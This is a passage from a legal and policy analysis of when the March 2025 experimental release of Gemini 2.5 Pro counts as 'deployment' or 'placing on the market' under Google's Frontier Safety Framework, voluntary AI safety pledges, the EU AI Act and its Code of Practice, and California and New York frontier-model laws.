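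The definition in version 2.0 also weakens Google's argument. Google described general availability deployments as "public deployments intended for production use" that have no significant restrictions on users or uses. This wording suggests that some public deployments are not intended for production, and an experimental release would be one of those. In Google's own terms, then, Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably deployed in March without being generally available. The rule's heading, "Pre-deployment review", suggests instead that nothing before general availability counted as deployment. The definition seems the better evidence, since Google wrote it specifically to explain the term.

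The definition of general availability also depends on a release's intended use and restrictions, whatever Google calls it. Google had promised paid access for "scaled production use", so the April preview arguably met that definition more than two months before Google called the model generally available.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published 24 days after the lawmakers' letter, no longer tied the rule to general availability. It required an approved safety case before any external deployment of a model that had reached a critical level for misuse. Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that these reviews take place "prior to external launches". They attributed the new version to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practices, and did not mention the letter. Google may well have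 drafted the change before the letter appeared.

Version 3.0 was also the first to link risk assessment to release. Google said it would assess a new frontier model "for the first external deployment", which leaves some doubt about whether it had to finish the assessment before deploying the model. Later versions of the model would need another assessment if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

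Google removed that doubt in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), where it said it would assess a new model's dangerous capabilities "prior to the first external deployment". A new glossary defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", including general releases to the public. It limits "low-risk" external deployments to small, private releases for particular groups or organisations, such as a release to a few trusted testers. Google can skip the assessment for these if an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable.

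An experimental release to every user of the Gemini app is an external deployment under this definition, and is too large and public to qualify for the exception. If version 3.1 had applied in March 2025, Google would have had to finish its dangerous-capability assessment of Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing the model to the public. To decide when an assessment is due, Google now uses a broader definition than the one the lawmakers proposed, since it also covers private releases to outsiders. Google did not mention the new timing in version 3.1's list of changes or in the short note it added to its September announcement.

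Version 3.1 also changed the rules for internal use. Under version 3.0, a model that could greatly accelerate AI research needed a review before large-scale internal use. Under version 3.1, the need for a review depends on what staff use the model for. It applies to "high-risk internal deployments", which are those that could enable a severe threat, for example by automating AI research or building internal security systems. A small research team could therefore trigger a review, while thousands of employees summarising documents with the same model might not. Models that are dangerous only because people could misuse them, for instance to plan a cyberattack, need no such review for internal use. For these models, Google relies on measures such as background checks and access restrictions.

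None of the four versions sets a deadline for publishing safety results. In version 3.1, Google aims to inform government authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated material risk to public safety, but it makes no similar promise to the public. Google could finish its tests before an experimental release, publish the model card three weeks later and still comply fully with that version.

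## What "deployment" means in the voluntary pledges

Google has revised its own Frontier Safety Framework three times, but it cannot revise its pledges to governments as easily. Critics of the Gemini 2.5 Pro release relied on three of these pledges: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the G7 code of conduct of October 2023. None of the three defines deployment, and each uses a different term for the event that triggers a duty.

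| Pledge | Internal risk assessment | External testing | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Before the public gets the product (stated as a principle) | Independent experts for "all major public releases"; no date | For "all new significant model public releases"; no deadline |
| Seoul | Before deploying | A general promise of external red-teaming with no date; results considered "as appropriate" | On capabilities, limitations and the company's risk process; no deadline |
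| G7 | Before deployment and placement on the market | At the same point, but only as guidance and in proportion to the risks | For "all new significant releases"; no deadline |

### The White House commitments

The Biden administration announced these commitments on 21 July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases" and made no exception for experimental models. Google has also described an experimental model as released. On 2 April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was available only as an experiment, a Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had finished certain tests "before the model was released". Google could still deny that the release was "significant", but it had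 introduced the model as its most advanced.

The commitments cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the date of each new release. Nolan and Kahn took it to mean the date of release and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly" covered. It would be covered on the other reading too, since it was far ahead of the models of 2023. The date matters more for other releases, because a company doesn't have to report on a powerful preview that trails a competitor's best model if the frontier is set at release, but has to report on almost every new flagship model if it is set at July 2023.

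The reports should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial tests of its "fitness for deployment". Companies may leave out results about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. That exception can hardly explain why Google's first model card had no such results, because Google published them 12 days later.

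The promise on outside testing is looser. The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, and to develop a testing regime that draws on independent experts for "all major public releases". They did not promise to use government testers or say when the experts would get the model. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) wrote that the companies had not made clear whether outside experts could test a model immediately before deployment, or only earlier versions that might still change. The companies also did not say how the results would affect the decision to deploy.

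The White House's introduction to the commitments was stricter. It described a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and listed external testing and publishing the results as parts of that duty. Read literally, this would make all three duties due before public access. But the passage describes a principle behind the commitments, and the numbered promises that follow have no such deadline, so it is better evidence of the commitments' purpose than of what the companies promised.

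The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the change of administration in January 2025 did not release Google from them.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*) with 16 companies on 21 May 2024. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deployment". It covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

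In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They also promised to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate". The promise to assess risks before deployment has no such qualification, which makes it the firmest deadline in any of the three pledges.

The companies promised much less about outside evaluations. The same paragraph says they "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The verb has changed from "will" to "should", and a company can consider outside results without arranging any outside evaluations itself. In the introduction to the Seoul commitments, the companies affirmed a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming" for severe threats, without the qualifier "as appropriate" but also without a date. A company that let outsiders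 test its frontier models only after release could argue that it had kept that promise, although one that never let them test would struggle to do so.

UK AISI has no special role in paragraph I either. The paragraph's examples of outside evaluators are independent third parties, a company's home government, and other bodies that its government considers appropriate. The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. This is arguable, because the UK government's press release on the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Even so, the fact that UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro late is weaker evidence of a breach than it might seem.

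Paragraph VII concerns public transparency about how a company carries out the commitments. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share it with trusted bodies, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company could probably satisfy this paragraph by describing its general process, without a separate report on each model. The introduction comes closer to requiring model cards, since the companies affirmed there that they would publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, but neither passage sets a deadline.

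In paragraph VIII, the companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved in assessing risks. Because of the words "if at all," a company can comply by stating that it uses no outside testers, but not by saying nothing. The paragraph has no date, and it is unclear whether the explanation must cover every model or only the company's usual practice. PauseAI accused Google of explicitly violating this paragraph, whereas Nolan and Kahn called Google's silence about government testing a potential violation.

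Under the Seoul commitments, companies may change their approach to all eight paragraphs if they announce the change publicly and give reasons. If Google had decided that experimental releases fell outside the commitments, it should have published an update saying so and explaining why. A remark by its head of product to a journalist after the release is a poor substitute for that update.

### The G7 code and Google's report to the OECD

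The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions that governments ask developers to take. The governments described it as voluntary guidance and asked for action "commensurate to the risks". Google committed to comply with it, according to Nolan and Kahn, but most of the code is worded as recommendations, using "should".

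The code is nevertheless the only one of the three pledges that specifies when external testing should happen. Under action 1, developers should use both internal and independent external testing at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". Action 2 covers the period "after deployment including placement on the market". The word "including" implies that placing a model on the market is only one kind of deployment, so a free experimental release could count even if the company has not started selling the model.

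Action 3 of the G7 code asks for transparency reports on "all new significant releases". The reports should include the results of red-teaming that tested a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". The otherwise similar White House passage uses "fitness for deployment". The G7 code apparently treats the two phrases as equivalent, which would mean that deployment begins where development ends. The code also asks companies to keep their reports up to date, so companies are expected to report on models that will later change.

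The OECD collects companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. Google (2025) published its answers on 22 April 2025, four weeks after the experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and six days after the first model card. Asked how it tests whether a model is fit for "moving beyond the development stage", Google described evaluations, red-teaming by internal and external teams, and "pre-launch testing" of applications that helps it decide whether to launch. It did not say at which release stage development ends. When asked how its reports reflect significant new releases, Google referred to its annual progress report on responsible AI and gave no timetable for individual models.

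In describing how it reduces risks, Google called "a gradual approach to deployment" a critical safeguard and listed the steps: internal testing, then release to trusted testers outside the company, then "opening up to a small portion of our user base". This suggests that Google saw deployment as a process that begins before all users have access. But the list starts with internal testing, so Google may have meant the steps that lead up to deployment. Neither reading helps Google's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had opened that model to all users of the Gemini app within six days, well past the last step on the list.

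The answers also bear on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments. Google explained that independent groups evaluate its frontier models "where appropriate", design their own tests and report periodically to its internal teams. It also said that "a government body" had taken part in testing Gemini 1.5. Google had therefore given a general explanation by 22 April, but this would not cover Gemini 2.5 Pro if the commitment requires a separate explanation for each model.

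These reports are a poor way to check what a company did before a particular release. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round and found that the flexible format made companies' answers hard to compare and left the reports' purpose and audience unclear. The OECD (2026) launched a revised version in June and invited companies to update their reports annually, but a model can go from experimental release to general availability to retirement between two updates.

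### The agreements of 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 uses "deployment" in a way that makes its exact meaning less important. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment"
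- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others

Because the monitoring covers both training and deployment, a company gains little by arguing that an experimental release counts as one rather than the other. Companies also have to do less at release under the accord than under the older pledges. The external auditor examines the company's controls but does not have to test each model before its public release, and Mascellino mentions neither public safety reports nor a definition of deployment. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that the text is only a page long and calls it "deliberately light-touch". Trump described it as "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards,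 so they could still agree on a definition of deployment.

When CAISI made its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it would conduct "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) summarised the new agreements as allowing evaluation "before public release" and further assessment after deployment. In that summary, public release and deployment are the same event, but Digital Policy Alert is an outside group and its wording may not match the agreements. CAISI's own statement describes only what CAISI will do and does not commit Google to wait for the results before opening a model to the public.

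The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 raises the same problem. It gives the government 30 days to review powerful models that companies choose to submit, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The effect of this review period depends on which release the government counts from. If a 30-day review of Gemini 2.5 Pro had ended at general availability, it would have begun on 18 May 2025, almost eight weeks after the public began using the model.

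The White House's unpublished framework for testing models may define "deployment". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the framework's details. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump to release it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the process works like a licensing regime in which the president decides when companies may release models to the public. If that is right, the government's view of what counts as a release already matters more than the companies', even though the process is formally voluntary.

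### Whether an experimental release triggers the older pledges

To deploy something ordinarily means to put it into use, and people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025. The Seoul commitments also refer throughout to "developing" and "deploying" models, with no stage in between, so an experimental release has to be one or the other. Google was still improving the model, but companies also improve finished models. An invitation-only test is harder to classify, because the ordinary meaning of "deploy" doesn't specify how many people must be using the model.

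The purposes of the pledges support the same reading. The companies justified the White House reports by saying that people should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they "use or interact with". Someone who used the experimental version in its first three weeks had no such report. In Seoul, the companies agreed that when they assess risks, they should consider whether their safeguards reduce the risks from "foreseeable use and misuse". People can misuse a model as soon as it is public, whether or not Google supports it for production use.

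Google does have an argument based on the pledges' purpose. Gradual release is itself a safety measure, as Google told the OECD. If every early release triggered every duty, a company might go straight from internal testing to a full launch, which would be more dangerous. This is a good reason to ask less of a company that gives a model to a few hundred trusted testers, but a weak reason to ask less when the model is released to everyone with a Gemini account.

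The signatories' reasonable expectations of one another are harder to establish. In the UK government's press release, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel, said that the commitments would help to establish "important best practices". Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the commitments' emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". None of the company representatives quoted there mentioned experimental releases or a deadline for reports. The signatories could reasonably have expected freedom to choose their methods and improve them over time.

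It would have been much less reasonable to expect that each company could decide for itself whether a public model was deployed. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said in the same press release that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough. The public cannot judge that if the duties start only when a company chooses to change a label. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the White House and G7 texts as involving safety evaluations "both prior to and post launch", which suggests that at least one other company in the White House group thought in terms of launches. The first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework also used "deployment" broadly.

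The critics' case on outside testing is weaker by the same test. Ee and O'Brien pointed out the gap in the White House commitments in 2023. Governments and companies could have closed it in the Seoul text the following year by requiring outside tests before release, but they wrote "as appropriate" instead. Whether they chose that wording deliberately or could not agree on anything firmer, no signatory could have read it as an unconditional promise.

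Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore most likely deployed on 25 March 2025, as the Seoul and G7 texts use the term. This was also a public release under the White House commitments. Google's duties applied despite the "experimental" label, but whether Google broke them depends on the duty.

### Three duties, three verdicts

Google may have breached paragraph I, but the available evidence does not prove it. Google owed an internal risk assessment by 25 March and said that it had tested the model first, so PauseAI's claim that it "effectively ignored" the paragraph is too strong. However, the dangerous-capability tests are undated. If Google ran them after 25 March, it could argue that paragraph I prescribes no particular test and that its results for Gemini 2.0 were enough. That would be a thin assessment of severe risks for a model that Google advertised as a major advance, and it would probably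 fall short of the pledge.

There is a weaker case that Google broke a promise by not giving the model to outside testers before release. The White House commitments require outside experts for a major release but do not specify when, and the Seoul commitments largely leave the use of outside evaluations to the company. Google did bring in outside groups, although UK AISI got the model only after the release. The G7 code gives the critics the most support because it asks for independent testing before deployment. Google did not follow that guidance unless one of the other testers had the model before 25 March. Google did less than the pledges encouraged, but it probably did not violate any clear requirement.

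Critics have the strongest case on publication. The White House commitments required a report on this release and made no exception for experiments. They set no deadline, and Google did eventually publish the promised report, so the delay was not a clear breach of the wording. But defenders of the lawmakers' letter were right that a promise to report normally means reporting in time to be useful. This report was meant to inform the model's users, so by that standard Google was late. When Nolan and Kahn called the missing report an "apparent violation" after 15 days, they were right about the pledge's purpose but went somewhat further than its text allows.

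Google's disclosure under Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments was a smaller failure. The company had explained in general terms how outsiders help assess its models, which may be all the paragraph requires. But it refused to tell reporters whether the British or American institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. A yes or no would have revealed nothing dangerous, and it is hard to see which exception in the Seoul commitments would have justified the refusal.

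## "Placing on the market" in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The voluntary pledges don't define "deployment", but the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, ties many of its duties to "placing on the market", which it defines. Lawmakers took the term from EU rules on products such as toys and machinery. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, so they did not yet apply when Gemini 2.5 Pro was released that March. That release is still a good example for applying the definition because its dates and terms are public.

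### The legal test

Under Article 3(9) of the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these definitions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

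For a free public preview that people in the EU can use, the test has five steps:

1. The product must be a general-purpose AI model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A leading Gemini model easily qualifies.
2. The company must supply the model for distribution or use. The Commission's examples include an API, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. Google offered the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro through its app and to developers.
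3. The supply must be on the EU market. A preview open to users in the EU meets this condition, wherever the developer has its headquarters.
4. The supply must be part of a commercial activity. A free preview can qualify, because the definition covers free supply. Google also promised prices for the experimental version within weeks and used data from free users to improve its products.
5. This must be the first time the company has made the model available there. For a model with no earlier release, that is the first day of the preview.

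On this reading, a company places the model on the market the day the preview opens. Neither definition depends on whether the model is finished, whether the company supports it for production use, or what the company calls the release.

A company can postpone the date its model is placed on the EU market by keeping a preview out of the EU, but limiting the preview to developers elsewhere may not be enough. Suppose Google gave a preview only to American developers, and one of them built it into an app sold in France. The Commission would consider the model to be on the EU market once the app was, and would treat Google as the model's provider. Google could avoid this by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the app's developer would take on the provider's duties.

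The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can contest the classification, but the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to lift it.

### Could a preview still count as testing?

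Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a company places a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping". Google could argue that an experimental release belongs to this pre-market phase because its purpose is to find faults and improve the model.

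Both exceptions end when the company places the model on the market, so neither determines when that happens. The Article 2(8) exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This weakens Google's argument, because millions of people using a chatbot for their own work are using it in real-world conditions.

A better argument comes from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The Commission says its examples of placement should be read in line with that handbook. According to the Blue Guide, a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by transferring pre-production units for testing or validation if those units are still in the stage of manufacture.

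Google described experimental models as typically unsuitable for production use, so they partly resemble that prototype. The Blue Guide's exception could plausibly cover a preview offered to a few businesses that agree to report faults, under terms that allow only evaluation and testing.

A public preview is much harder to fit into the exception. The handbook's rule concerns units transferred for testing, whereas most users of the Gemini app want an answer to a question and can use that answer as they like. The Commission's examples of placement include chatbots and mobile apps, with no exception for beta versions. If a feedback button were enough to exempt a model, a company could serve the whole EU for years without placing the model on the market.

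Rules elsewhere in the Act also count against Google's argument. EU law allows companies to test "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain tools for hiring or policing, on the public before placing them on the market, but only under supervision or with a formal testing plan. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this kind of testing to more high-risk products but did not create a similar route for general-purpose models. If an ordinary public preview did not count as placing a model on the market, developers of general-purpose models would have more freedom to test on the public than makers of high-risk systems, with none of the safeguards.

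The Commission's reading is therefore the better one for a free preview open to the general public. The contrary reading is most plausible for small, private tests, and the Commission says that each case needs its own assessment.

### What a developer must finish before placement

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Most of the detailed deadlines come from a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other independent experts led the drafting of the relevant part, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The table lists the main duties for signatories, including one that comes from the Act itself.

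| Duty | When it is due | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model (under the Act) | Within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | None on timing |
| Approve a safety framework | Within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before placement | None on timing |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before placement | No need to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate |
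| Have outside evaluators test the model | As part of the full assessment, so before placement | A similarly safe model, or no qualified evaluator available |
| Give the AI Office a Model Report | By placement | A delay of up to 15 business days, under conditions |
| Publish a summary of the report | No deadline | Only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |

The first duty can arise before training finishes, because companies plan their use of computing power in advance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may therefore know about a model months before the public does.

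The full assessment has four stages. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

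The Model Report contains the reasons for that decision. The signatory must also include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. This is far more than Google published in its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the report goes to the AI Office. The signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

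The Seoul commitments largely leave outside testing to the company's discretion, but the Code requires signatories to ensure that qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators do not have to belong to a government body, so a signatory could comply without giving the model to UK AISI. They must have enough time, and the drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and testing methods. For a release on 25 March 2025, a test of that length would have had to begin by 25 February.

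Signatories can skip outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The second is when they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable. This exception may matter in practice, because the Commission acknowledges that the field of outside evaluators is still developing.

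The duty to have outside evaluators test a model before the company places it on the market also implies that giving them access for that purpose is not itself placement. A developer can therefore share a model with safety testers without triggering the obligations that begin at placement, and does not need a public preview to get their feedback.

### Delays, gradual releases and similar models

A signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, how the company decided to proceed and whether the model materially changes the overall risks from AI. The detailed test results can follow later, but the Code allows no similar delay for the assessment itself.

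The Code accepts an argument close to Google's best defence in 2025, that testing and publishing are separate duties, but it caps the delay and requires the main reasons up front. If these rules had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longest possible delay would have ended on 15 April, one day before Google published its first model card and 13 days before it published the dangerous-capability results. The comparison is not exact, because Google's card was public and a Model Report goes to a regulator.

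The Code has no exemption for gradual releases. It lists them as an example of a safeguard, in which a company can limit API access to vetted users at first and expand it "based on post-market monitoring". The Code's glossary defines post-market monitoring as starting when the company places the model on the market, so at least in this example, the model is already on the market while access is limited to vetted users.

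The Code lists "collecting end-user feedback" first among the ways to monitor a model after it is placed on the market, so gathering feedback cannot show that a model has yet to reach the market.

A gradual release can still affect how much work signatories must do. They must match their safeguards to their release strategy, and they choose when to run lighter tests, for example when more users get access. A company that starts with a small group might reasonably accept a risk that it would not accept for the general public, but it cannot leave the full assessment until the last stage.

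The rule on similar models offers more relief. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference that could materially raise the risk.

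The older model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets the second condition, so Google could in principle use it as the comparison, provided Google has no good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. That might help with a smaller or cheaper model, but rarely with a new flagship, which companies usually release because it scores higher than the last one.

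### When a preview becomes generally available

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its "large pre-training run", the long first stage of training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after placing it on the market, is part of the same lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, stresses that the developer's later work never creates a new model. Other parties who modify a model can become providers of a new one, normally if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

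General availability is therefore not a second placement on the market. If a company opened a preview in March and declared the model generally available in June, it placed the model on the market in March, even if the June version is much better. Changing the label does not by itself require a new Model Report, and the company can describe planned versions in the first report.

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed what the model can do. If the signatory caused the change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed version. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it, unless it qualifies for the 15-day delay.

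How the Code would apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the meaning of "materially", for which the Code sets no numerical threshold. The model in the June technical report did better on hard hacking challenges than the March and May versions, but it still had not reached a critical level. A regulator could call that improvement a material change in capability, while Google could reply that its reasons for accepting the risk still held.

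Even without such a change, signatories normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, including models that remain in preview. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if they will replace it with a more capable model within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe for every risk.

Treating all versions as one model makes it harder for developers to avoid duties by labelling a release "preview" or "experimental", but it can also give them more time to comply. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The Commission applies this grace period to a model's entire lifecycle, so it seems to cover later versions built on the same pre-training run. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualifies whichever of its 2025 releases counts as placing it on the market.

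If a model had a public preview in July 2025 and became generally available in September, its developer would have wanted the preview to count as placement on the market, because that would have given it two more years to comply. A developer that used the preview date to qualify for the grace period could hardly argue that a later date applied to the safety assessment.

### Use inside the company

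A model can be placed on the market before any outsider has access to it. The Commission's last example is a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If Google used an unreleased model to decide which job applicants in Dublin got an interview, that model would probably count as placed on the market.

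Coding and research are harder to classify. Google's staff used Gemini 4 Argon for such work for some weeks before its announcement. Google could not run its services without software, but it could probably have written that software without this model. The Commission does not explain how important a model must be to count as "essential".

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, December 2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The memorandum sets out arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act arguably does cover them, unless the company developed the model and uses it solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which Google has named as one of its outside testers.

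The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a working product built around a model, such as a chatbot. It covers companies that put a system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. A chatbot for Google's employees in Paris could qualify. The Act has no equivalent wording for a model on its own, which a company can only place on the market.

Pistillo also argues that the exclusion for testing in Article 2(8) covers work before internal deployment, but not the deployment itself. If so, a model would leave the testing phase once staff started to rely on it for their work, and a public preview would be well outside the exclusion.

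The main difficulty is the definition of making a model available, because a company that uses its own model does not obviously supply it to anyone, and internal use does not take place on a market. The Commission's example shows that it will interpret the definition broadly when internal use affects outsiders. Covering all internal use would require an even broader interpretation, and Pistillo notes that the Act, unlike California's law, does not expressly mention internal use.

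Whether a preview counts as placing a model on the market matters less in practice if the company later releases the model. Signatories to the Code have to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and decide whether those risks are acceptable for use as well as release. The rules leave the largest gap for a powerful model that a company keeps to itself, because the deadline for the full assessment depends on a placement that may never happen.

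### Google's position and the Commission's powers

Google has signed the Code. It announced on 30 July 2025 that it would do so, three days before the duties began to apply. When overseeing signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Companies that do not sign have to show by other means that they comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, but it can count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine.

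The Commission could not fine anyone in the first year. If a signatory did not fully carry out its commitments straight away, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the duties already applied, so a company that opened a new preview in late 2025 still had to meet them.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safeguards and order a company to recall a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has said it will fine companies that were "not fully compliant on that date". That wording leaves some doubt about whether it would fine a company that delivered a report after its deadline in 2025 but was fully compliant by August 2026.

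The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available", or the exclusion for testing. It postponed many of the rules on high-risk AI systems and removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. The Code therefore remains a voluntary way to show compliance, and the European Union described such codes as having "limited legal effect".

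The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. The office can inspect a company's premises when investigating these systems. The Gemini app and the model behind it would normally have the same supervisor, so Google could gain little by presenting a preview as an app feature instead of a model release.

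A binding answer on previews would take time, because the Commission would have to find a breach that depended on the date of placement and the company would have to challenge that decision in court. Until then, the public will have trouble checking whether developers submit their Model Reports on time. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain that companies submit these reports through a confidential platform.

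## "Deploy" in the California and New York laws

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer sends its main safety report to a regulator. California and New York require developers to publish one by the time they "deploy" the model. Under the states' shared definition, whether a release counts as deployment depends on why the developer is giving people access, but not on whether the model is finished or what the developer calls the release. Google's argument about feedback therefore has more support in these laws than in the voluntary pledges.

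California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

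### The shared definition

Under the California law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deployment. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exception, word for word.

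Under the basic rule in California and New York, a developer can deploy a model by giving it to a single outside business for free, whereas the EU test requires a commercial activity. A company's own employees are presumably not third parties, so internal use is not deployment.

Both laws cover only "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a model could in principle be below the threshold as a preview and above it when its developer declares it finished. Most of the safety duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google's revenue is far above that figure.

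### Whether a public preview fits the exception

Suppose Google released a new frontier model to the public today, free and labelled "experimental", partly to gather feedback. The release would count as deployment because people outside the company would be using the model, unless the primary purpose of the release was to develop or evaluate it.

Google would have a serious argument that the exception applies. Users of an early version find faults that the company's testers missed, and Google can fix them before it declares the model finished. Its use of free users' data to improve its products and its warning that experimental models were typically unsuitable for production both fit that purpose. Because the exception concerns only the primary purpose, Google could have other reasons for the release, such as publicity, and still qualify.

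But a release that is only partly for feedback does not qualify, because development and evaluation have to matter more than anything else the company hopes to gain. A regulator would probably judge this by what the company did, since any company can write "for evaluation" on a product page.

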